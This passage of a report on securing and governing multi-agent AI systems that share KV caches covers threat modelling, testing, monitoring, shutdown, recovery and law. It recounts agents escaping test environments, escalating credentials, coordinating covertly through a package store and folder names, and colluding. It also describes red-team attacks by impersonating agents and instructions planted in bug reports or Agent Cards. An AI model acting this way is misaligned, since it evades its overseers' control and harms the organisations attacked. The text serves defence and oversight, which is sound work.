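A threat model lists a system's parts, who might attack them and what could go wrong. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent system into seven layers: models, data, agent software, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the ecosystem where agents meet users and one another. Each layer has its own list of threats, such as poisoned data or an agent that impersonates another. MAESTRO's *Quickstart* offers a 30-minute version with five steps: describing the system's purpose, mapping its layers, marking the trust boundaries, listing the main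 threats and choosing defences. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties that should not fully trust each other. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, applies a catalogue of agent threats to multi-agent systems in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025).

The firm's 500 agents have up to 249,500 directed channels, so it would group channels by type instead of listing each one. For each type, it would ask what an attacker could do from different positions. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, distinguishes attackers who control outside content, a user account, an agent, or shared infrastructure. Some threats involve several layers at once. For example, an instruction planted in a bug report could enter one agent's cache, pass through the cache pool and influence an agent that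 is allowed to publish code.

A threat model gives the firm a list of tests to run, but it can omit channels that nobody intended. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident first noticed one another through a package store, which showed what other agents had fetched. A diagram of official message channels would not have included this store. The firm should therefore list everything that one agent can change and another can observe, including file names.

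Published security frameworks also have gaps. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) says that the guide does not adequately model unsafe delegation or covert coordination that emerges between agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's guidance on agents scored highest, with 65.3% coverage, and the frameworks as a group were weakest on unpredictable behaviour and data leakage. These scores are only a rough indication, because a generative AI model drafted the list of threats.

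A threat model also goes out of date whenever the system changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* recommends making threat modeling part of the automated process that builds and releases software. The firm could then block any release that adds a store or channel missing from the threat model.

### Giving each agent an identity and little access

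If each agent has its own identity, the firm can tell which one acted and block it without stopping the rest. Each agent should also have only the access its work requires. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends credentials that are narrow in scope and expire quickly. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the package store to turn their shared credential into an administrator's.

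The firm must also control who can register an agent. In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), testers attacked a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. They registered three agents with official-sounding names and had each one tell its targets that the other two could confirm its story. Many targets complied, and some disclosed private information. Each agent's identity should therefore be traceable to a person or team the firm already knows.

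A cache should have the same access restrictions as the text it was computed from, such as a confidential file, because an agent that can load the cache can often recover what the sender read.

The firm can check these rules automatically by using each agent's credential to request files and caches from the other 24 projects, which takes 12,000 checks. The results would show whether the settings work, but not whether an agent might misuse its legitimate access or whether the service that issues credentials has a flaw.

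### Choosing which links carry caches

The firm might adopt four rules:

- Agents on the same project that run the same model version may share caches.
- Agents on different projects exchange only text.
- An agent that reads web pages or outside bug reports passes on text but never its cache.
- If the firm adds a different model, that model reads the text itself until the firm has tested how the pair handles harmful requests after a handoff.

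Under these rules, at most 9,500 of the 249,500 channels carry caches, and an altered cache can reach 19 other agents instead of 499. A keyed digest on each cache would reveal any changes made after the sender signed it. The store's own labels are not enough, because they can be wrong. OpenAI reports that its agents got the package store to save an attacker's software image under the name of a trusted one, although it found no evidence that any workload loaded the image.

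The rules do not stop a compromised agent from signing a harmful cache for its own project or sending harmful text to another project. The server that runs the model might also reuse caches across projects unless the firm configures it to keep each project's caches separate.

### Testing the assembled system

Testing each model alone would miss failures in which every agent seems to behave reasonably. In one of Microsoft Research's tests, an attacker told an agent that it was an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and should report back on that agent's setup. The first agent sent the second a friendly questionnaire. The second answered with its user's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the first passed the answers on. The attacker never contacted the second agent, so neither agent could see the whole attack.

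Models that resist attacks individually may still form a vulnerable network. Microsoft says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, while even GPT-5 struggled in the network tests. The models and attacks differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the network.

The firm can isolate the effect of cache sharing by running each test with one agent, with a team that exchanges text, and with the same team sharing caches. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of failures that could also occur in a single agent, but only six included a single agent for comparison. They also found that studies define attack success rates differently, so the firm should compare its results with its own baseline instead of published rates.

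The table shows tests the firm could run with harmless stand-ins for real attacks.

| Test | Stop the rollout if |
|---|---|
| Plant an instruction to print a codeword in an outside bug report | The codeword spreads further with shared caches than with text |
| Put a fake password in one project's files | An agent on another project recovers any of it |
| Alter a cache, or resend one from an old session or model version | Any agent loads it |
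| Reject a step that contains an instruction, then roll back | The agent still follows the instruction |
| Pass harmful requests through a handoff | The receiver complies significantly more often than when it reads them itself |
| Have one agent with valid credentials send harmful caches | The harm reaches another project |
| Switch off cache sharing at the busiest time of day | The servers cannot handle the extra work |

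These tests cover only failures that the firm has thought of. Outside testers can look for others, and several companies sell automated attack services. However, *GreyZone* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks provide limited evidence of how well such services find problems in real applications. The firm could check a service by planting known flaws in a copy of its system and counting how many the service finds.

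### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the firm runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or 100 failures a day at 10,000 runs a day. As a rule of thumb, the failure rate after $n$ clean trials could be as high as about $3/n$. To limit failures to one a day, the firm would need about 30,000 clean trials.

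Trials are often less independent than they look. If the firm tests 10 code repositories 30 times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the repository, it has effectively run 10 independent trials. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Tests can also change the agents. On Microsoft Research's platform, the attacks started a discussion that led one agent to write a popular post about privacy. Other agents later echoed the post when they refused attacks that had worked before. Each trial should therefore start with fresh copies of any agents that have memory, or later trials may make the system look safer than it was at the start.

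The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble what the agents will encounter in use. An attacker looks for the cases that fail, so an attack can work almost every time even when the average failure rate is low.

### Why a pass at 10 agents says little about 10,000

A larger population completes more runs, so it produces more failures even if the failure rate per run stays constant. That rate can also rise if each agent interacts with more others. Suppose all agents read from one shared pool, and a bad entry from one agent has a 2% chance of compromising each reader. With 10 agents, a compromised agent compromises 0.18 others on average, so the compromise eventually stops spreading. With 10,000 agents, it compromises about 200.

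Project boundaries keep this number from growing. If each agent shares caches with only 19 others, a compromised agent compromises 0.38 others on average, whether the firm has 500 agents or 10,000. A test of one project is then a much better guide to the whole firm, if the boundaries hold.

Some behaviour is also too rare to appear in a small test. In the Hugging Face incident, at most about 6% of the agents used the message board. A random sample of ten agents would have included fewer than one of them on average, and one agent alone would have had nobody to cooperate with.

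Published tests rarely approach these sizes. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests a team of five agents that run a simulated industrial plant, while an attacker poses as an outsider, an insider, a compromised supplier or a compromised assistant agent. Microsoft Research's platform had over 100 agents, but its test of a self-spreading message involved six. The message reached all six and circulated for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls, until the agents reached their action limits. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 kept the same agents throughout and the other two allowed only limited additions, so these evaluations provide little evidence about systems that grow while they run.

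### Enlarging in stages

The firm can collect evidence at each size before moving to the next. The table assumes that every run before each stage was clean.

| Stage | Evidence before it starts | Runs a day | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 project, 20 agents | 300 test runs | 400 | 4 |
| 5 projects, 100 agents | 3,000 runs in the first stage, about 8 days | 2,000 | 2 |
| 25 projects, 500 agents | 30,000 runs in the second stage, 15 days | 10,000 | 1 |

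The last column assumes that the failure rate does not rise as the deployment grows. The firm can check this only after adding agents, so it should watch most closely just after each expansion. The figures also assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, there could be twice as many failures as the figures show.

After a failure, the firm should go back a stage, fix the cause and start the count again. A new model version or a new kind of cache should also restart the count, because earlier runs tested a different system.

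One failure a day may be acceptable if an agent only has to repeat a task, but not if it leaks a customer's password. To show with the same confidence that leaks happen at most once a year, the firm would need about 11 million runs without a leak, or three years of work by all 500 agents. Testing is too slow for this, so the firm should keep customers' passwords out of the agents' reach.

### Monitoring and shutdown after the Hugging Face incident

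OpenAI's changes after the incident offer a model for this part of the plan. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says that the company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on severe risks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, it paused reinforcement learning for new models while it strengthened its research environments. Its technical report describes the following measures, some of them still in development:

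- Run risky code in virtual machines, and enforce network limits separately at the virtual machine and at the cluster of servers around it.
- Restrict or replace shared services that could provide a way out.
- Use AI models to attack the environment regularly and check that its protections still work.
- Monitor agents' written reasoning and actions, aim to notify staff within 30 minutes, and call them at any hour about the most severe alerts.
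- Pause the activity if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false.
- Build tools that can stop every run of a given agent type or task at once.
- Decide in advance who may pause, isolate and restart systems.
- Train and test agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels.

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this judgement in hindsight, after learning what behaviour to look for. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Reasoning monitors also depend on agents writing down their reasoning, so they would detect little in a team like LatentMAS, whose agents pass on reasoning without writing it out.

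If staff at the coding firm took 30 minutes to decide whether an alert was real, about 200 runs would start in that time. Software should therefore switch off cache sharing immediately after an unambiguous failure, such as an agent loading a cache with an invalid digest. The agents can then go back to text and process what they need themselves.

Monitors need to follow a task across agents to catch less obvious failures. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends checking whole chains of actions, because each step may look harmless alone. Microsoft Research recommends limiting how many times agents can forward a message, quarantining suspected outbreaks, and logging where information came from.

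Human approval can cover only a small share of actions. If each of the 10,000 daily runs needed one 30-second approval, reviewers would spend 83 hours a day on approvals. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking.

A shutdown also requires a complete inventory. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had stopped all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on July 29 they discovered and stopped another version. The firm should practise shutting down its agents and check for itself that none are still running.

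### Recovering after a compromise

What an attack leaves behind can still be used after the attack is stopped. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI took the compromised package store offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes that agents had exploited. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. The next day, agents built a new message board by writing messages in folder names. On July 19, agents running a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store's cache and used them to regain administrator access.

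Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. To recover from a compromise, an operator has to find everything that came from it, revoke access that agents passed on, repair the stored data and confirm that the system is secure again.

The coding firm has one advantage here, because it can delete its whole cache pool and recompute it from text. If it discovered an altered cache, it would:

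1. Stop agents from reading or writing shared caches.
2. Save the altered cache and the logs for investigators.
3. Replace the credentials and signing keys the attacker could have used.
4. Delete the altered cache and every cache computed from it, or the whole pool if the records are incomplete.
5. Restore the affected agents' memory and configuration from clean copies.
6. Review the code those agents wrote after they first loaded the altered cache.
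7. Repeat the tests and restart with one project.

Reviewing the code may take longest, because deleting a cache does not remove a flaw that an agent has already written into a program. To find the affected code, the firm needs to record which agent made each cache, from which text and earlier caches, and which agents loaded it.

Investigations can be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits during six days of work at OpenAI, though it examined only part of the incident. The firm should also choose its investigation tools in advance. Hugging Face had to switch to an open model on its own servers during the breach, and the Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to have such a model ready in case a commercial model's safeguards block urgent analysis.

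### Do the protections cost more than sharing saves?

The answer depends partly on how widely agents share caches. Suppose every run begins with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions and documentation, and the servers keep caches all day. The table uses the cache size of Qwen3-4B, and larger models generally need more storage.

| Who shares a cache | Times a day the model processes the text | Storage |
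|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and agents do not reuse their own | 10,000 | None |
| Nobody, but each agent reuses its own | 500 | 1.5 TB |
| Agents on the same project | 25 | 74 GB |
| All agents | 1 | 3 GB |

In this example, the firm avoids 95% of the processing if each agent reuses only its own cache. Sharing caches within projects raises this to 99.75% and cuts storage by a factor of 20. Sharing them across the whole firm saves almost no further processing, but means that one altered cache could affect every agent.

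Handing over half-finished jobs could save more, because the receiver would otherwise have to process the sender's long history. LCGuard would preserve most of that saving. For handoffs between different models, separate speed tests suggest that the CacheBridge mapper and HandoffGuard together would take about a quarter as long as a fresh prefill.

Having the receiver reread outside content removes the saving from sharing a cache of it. Before building the system, the firm should therefore measure how much of what its agents read comes from outside. If most of it does, few handoffs could safely use a cache, and the savings might not cover the cost of testing, monitoring and keeping records. The firm could then let each agent reuse its own caches while the agents keep exchanging text with each other.

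## Standards, law and responsibility

The coding firm in the previous section can set rules for all its agents because it runs them itself. A firm that accepts KV caches from another company cannot see how that company made them, so it also depends on contracts, standards and law. Lawmakers and standards bodies have mostly written rules for single models or products. A rule that protects a system of agents must cover harm that arises between them, and if the agents share internal states, it must also cover data that people cannot read. Some official measures already cover harm between agents, but whether they cover unreadable data usually depends on how regulators interpret general wording.

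### Three layers of governance

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues divide the governance of multi-agent systems into three layers and find gaps in all of them. The layers are institutional frameworks, such as laws and official guidance; the protocols agents use to contact tools and one another; and runtime governance, which is software that enforces rules while agents work. Regulators usually certify one model, hold one deployer liable and audit one chain of responsibility, but a group of agents can cause harm even when each one follows its own rules.

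*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, distinguishes miscoordination between agents with the same goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, in which agents cooperate against people's interests. Shared internal states could contribute to each. A badly translated cache could make cooperative agents miscoordinate, a rival could send a harmful cache, and a channel that people can't read could hide collusion. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also warn of hidden collusion if agents under separate control share their reasoning directly as numbers.

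Companies may not fix these problems voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions while others get much of the benefit. Suppose ten companies exchange caches through the same mapper, and a $100,000 test of the mapper would prevent $300,000 in losses spread evenly among them. Each company would save only $30,000, so none has a financial reason to pay for the test alone.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that one careless participant can endanger the rest. For example, a single tool server with malicious tool descriptions can compromise every agent that connects to it. Concentrating on the largest firms, as regulators often do, would therefore not be enough. Nobody sees the whole system, since model developers do not see how customers combine their models, and customers do not see one another's agents.

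### What European law covers

The EU AI Act is the most developed AI law in the world, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that it does not mention multi-agent risks. Two sets of duties in the Act could still apply to agents that share caches.

The first applies to developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models that agents run on, who must follow rules on transparency and risk reduction. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If a company connects models from three developers, each developer is responsible for its own model, but these rules do not clearly require anyone to assess the combination.

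The Commission may soon have to decide how far these powers extend. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had left their test environments and attacked other organisations. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

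The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers disagree about whether this exemption applies to these incidents, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, a developer could run tens of thousands of agents internally without these duties. If it does not, developers running such populations would have these duties, but a company that only connects other developers' models probably would not.

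The second set of duties applies to high-risk systems. These include AI for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit decisions, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* says the logs must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

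These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logging duty now starts on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

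A team of agents can form one high-risk system, so the logging duty can cover many agents at once. It is less clear what the team must record about its caches. A log entry might show that one agent sent another a cache at 10:02 without showing what the cache conveyed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a similar criticism of logs for people who work with AI, arguing that lists of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In a team that shares caches, a log of text inputs and outputs would also omit part of what the agents told each other.

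Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour. An attacker who alters a cache in storage fits that description well. A business partner that has permission to send caches but sends harmful ones fits it less clearly. If refusals weaken after a handoff between honest agents, no outsider is involved, so a regulator would have to treat the problem as a lack of robustness.

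Many systems that share caches would fall outside these duties. The clinic's booking agent and the coding assistant, for example, would probably not count as high-risk.

### Guidance in the United States and elsewhere

The United States has no comparable federal law. Three major proposals in Congress would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

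Federal agencies have issued voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February. The initiative has three lines of work: supporting industry-written standards, removing obstacles to protocols that let agents work together, and researching security and identity, including for interactions among agents. NIST is also preparing security controls that cover multi-agent systems, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe as unfinished.

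On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and remedies for them, with comments open until December 18. NIST intends the taxonomy to supply common terms for later standards, though it creates no duties itself. If it includes terms for altered caches and compromised mappers, later standards can refer to these problems precisely.

More practical advice came in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October. NIST's centre for advanced AI wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" for the systems it covers, and it explicitly includes systems made up of several sub-agents. Its recommendations include:

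- limiting agents' communication to intended channels;
- finding and restricting channels through which agents could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored;
- building ways to stop agents quickly;
- expecting agents to find and exploit security flaws often.

The guidance therefore applies to systems of agents, and its advice on weights covers one kind of learned representation. Its advice on channels only partly covers caches, because an operator can approve a channel for caches without knowing how those caches affect the agents that receive them.

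Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that Singapore's voluntary framework of January 2026 was the first designed for agentic systems, and the only one that acknowledges coordination risks such as cascading errors. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, promises outside testing and shared incident alerts but sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

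### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

An agent identifier connects an agent to the person or company responsible for it. Without one, an outside firm that receives a harmful message may not know whom to contact or block. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose combining traceable identifiers, logs that reveal tampering, and signed records of what agents proposed and did.

Experts disagree about whether this requires new technology. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that existing identity systems are inadequate because they were designed for people and long-lived machines, while agents may exist only briefly and depend on one another. NIST, however, says that established methods for delegating access can handle many uses of agents within companies, and that emerging standards are adding new capabilities.

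The difference may matter most when agents delegate across companies. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how agents differ from other software and what changes existing standards need. The proposed project would also examine logs that trace each action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In October, NIST followed up with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

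An identifier can show who sent a cache, but investigators would also need to know how the sender made it. A useful record would list the source model and its version, any mapper, the earlier caches involved, and the fingerprints of the source text and the finished cache. These records would take little storage. At one kilobyte per question, 100,000 questions a day would produce about 100 megabytes of records, compared with the 28 terabytes of caches in the earlier example.

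The caches themselves would be better evidence, but thieves could reconstruct private text from them. A duty to keep every cache could therefore make a breach more harmful. One compromise would be to keep the small records for every transfer and delete full caches after a short time unless an alert or complaint gives a reason to save them.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures. Their voluntary practices for reporting incidents include notifying affected parties and the government. They also define a near-miss as a case in which no control incident happened but the risk of one was foreseeable or imminent.

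The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, such as those caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model. If an outsider altered a cache, that would normally be a cybersecurity incident. But if an agent breaks its operator's rules because a mapper that no attacker had compromised lost part of the agent's instructions, that could be a control incident. The operator may not know at first which has happened, so a reporting system should accept reports before the cause is known.

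### What agent protocols leave out

Two protocols have become de facto standards for connecting agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. Both companies have since handed their protocols to organisations under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects.

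Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that both protocols standardise how messages travel and how agents discover what other agents can do. MCP has required OAuth 2.1, a standard method of authentication, since June 2025, though not all implementations use it. However, neither protocol defines enforceable limits on agents' actions or records of origin reliable enough for an audit.

These omissions affect text as well as caches, but they matter more for caches because the receiver cannot read a cache. Authentication can confirm that a message came from a known company, but not which model computed a cache, what text that model processed, or whether a mapper translated the result. Two firms could agree to attach a record of these details to each cache, along with the keyed digest described earlier, but they would have to design the arrangement themselves, and a third firm might use an incompatible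 one.

In the A2A protocol, agents describe their abilities in public files called Agent Cards, which other agents treat as trusted data. Attackers can plant instructions in these cards. If developers extended the cards to list supported cache formats, an attacker could also present a tampered model as a compatible source of caches. A receiver should therefore verify such claims independently before accepting any.

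The third layer, runtime governance, could enforce some rules that protocols leave to the participants. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite simulations by Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which agents acted for competing companies and chose how much to produce. Telling the agents not to collude had no measurable effect. Collusion fell when the researchers used a "governance graph", a public list of permitted actions and penalties, with separate software to enforce and log them.

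Runtime controls can restrict which agents exchange internal states, but they are much less able to restrict what those states convey. Software does not need to understand a cache's contents to reject it for lacking a valid digest or coming from an unapproved model. But it cannot reliably enforce a rule such as "no cache may contain a plan to fix prices", because decoders still miss or invent too much.

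### Who is responsible for a bad handoff?

Suppose a construction company uses a payment agent from firm C. Firm A's model reads the invoices, and firm B's mapper translates A's caches for C's agent. One invoice is for €14,200. A's model reads it correctly, but the translation garbles the digits and C's agent pays €41,200. The supplier goes bankrupt before returning the extra €27,000. The translation lost the kind of detail that mappers lost in tests, and no attacker was involved.

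| Firm | What it could have checked | Records it probably has |
|---|---|---|
| A, source model | Whether its model read the amount correctly | The invoice and perhaps the original cache |
| B, mapper | How often the mapper garbles numbers for this pair of models | Test results, but nothing about this payment if the mapper runs on C's servers |
| C, payment agent | Whether the payment matched the invoice | The agent's log and perhaps the translated cache |

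C had the easiest check, because ordinary software could have compared the two amounts before the agent paid. However, C might not have had the invoice as text, since the handoff was meant to avoid rereading it. A could have solved this by sending the amount as text alongside the cache.

An investigator could run three tests to find the cause. Firm A's model would state the amount from its own cache, C's agent would read the invoice directly, and C's agent would continue from the translated cache again. If the first two gave €14,200 and the third repeatedly gave €41,200, the error would have occurred in the handoff.

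These tests require the exact versions of both models and the mapper, as well as the caches or a way to rebuild them. With Qwen3-4B, the cache for an invoice and its instructions totalling 2,000 tokens would take up about 295 megabytes before translation. A could save space by keeping only the text and recomputing the cache. But rounding differences between machines can change the numbers slightly, so the new cache might not match the original fingerprint.

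If A and C dispute who created the cache, a fingerprint made with a digital signature can prove to a court which of them did. Only A has the private key that makes the signature, and anyone can check it with A's public key. A keyed digest cannot prove this, because A and C both hold the secret key, so either could have made it.

Even a clear technical finding may not settle who is legally responsible. Firm A can show that its cache was accurate, B that the mapper met its advertised average accuracy, and C that its agent paid the amount it received. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that product-liability claims are poorly suited to cases where every component works as specified. Other claims require a clear chain of cause and effect, which may be impossible to establish when several companies each control and see only part of a system.

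The AI Act would probably not settle the matter. Paying invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the logging duty for high-risk systems has not started anyway. The rules for general-purpose models might apply to the developers of the two models, but less clearly to B, whose mapper only translates between them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but it compensates people, not companies. The construction company would therefore have to rely mainly on contract law and general negligence law. Its most direct claim would be against C, which could then try to recover the money from A or B.

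Responsibility for some harms is even harder to assign because they appear only in statistics. In the worst case that Baser and colleagues measured without an attacker, a Ministral model complied with 25.0% of harmful requests when it read them itself and 49.6% after a handoff. If the handoff never made the model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered, it caused about half of the harmful answers that followed a handoff (24.6 of every 49.6). That figure alone would not settle a civil case that depended on whether the handoff was more likely than not the cause. An investigator could rerun the request in question without the handoff, but only if someone had kept the necessary records.

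### Specific rules now, or general duties?

One reason for specific rules is that companies could easily meet their current duties and still miss the problem. A company could keep a complete text log and test each of its models thoroughly, yet never examine what happens when one model continues from another's cache. These handoffs can weaken refusals even without an attacker, so the risk does not depend on unusually skilled criminals. Companies also have little incentive to pay for tests that mostly protect others. Adding records of origin to a protocol is also easier before many companies have built incompatible systems.

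Those who prefer to wait can reply that most agents still exchange text, and that the evidence on handoffs comes mainly from small open models. The methods are also changing quickly, so a law that named KV caches might not cover compressed messages or hidden states, and one that required mappers to pass a particular test might soon apply to a design that nobody uses. Requiring auditors to be able to read every internal state would in practice ban latent communication, because current decoders cannot read them all.

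General duties already cover the clearest harms. A company that lets an intruder alter its caches has a security failure, whatever format the data is in. If a patient's diagnosis leaks from a clinic's cache to someone with no right to it, privacy law should not treat the leak differently just because the recipient had to reconstruct the text.

On balance, the evidence justifies making the standards and guidance under general laws more specific, but it does not yet justify a separate law on shared internal states. Regulators could say that an internal state needs the same protection as the text it came from. They could also ask companies that send caches to one another to attach a signed record of origin, and to test each model in the setup customers will use, including any handoff. None of these requirements depends on a particular cache format or mapper.

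There is time to do this before the AI Act's logging duty begins in December 2027, and NIST's draft taxonomy is already open for comment. The case for mandatory tests of handoffs would be much stronger if the largest commercial models also became less likely to refuse harmful requests, or if companies began exchanging caches in areas such as medicine and payments.
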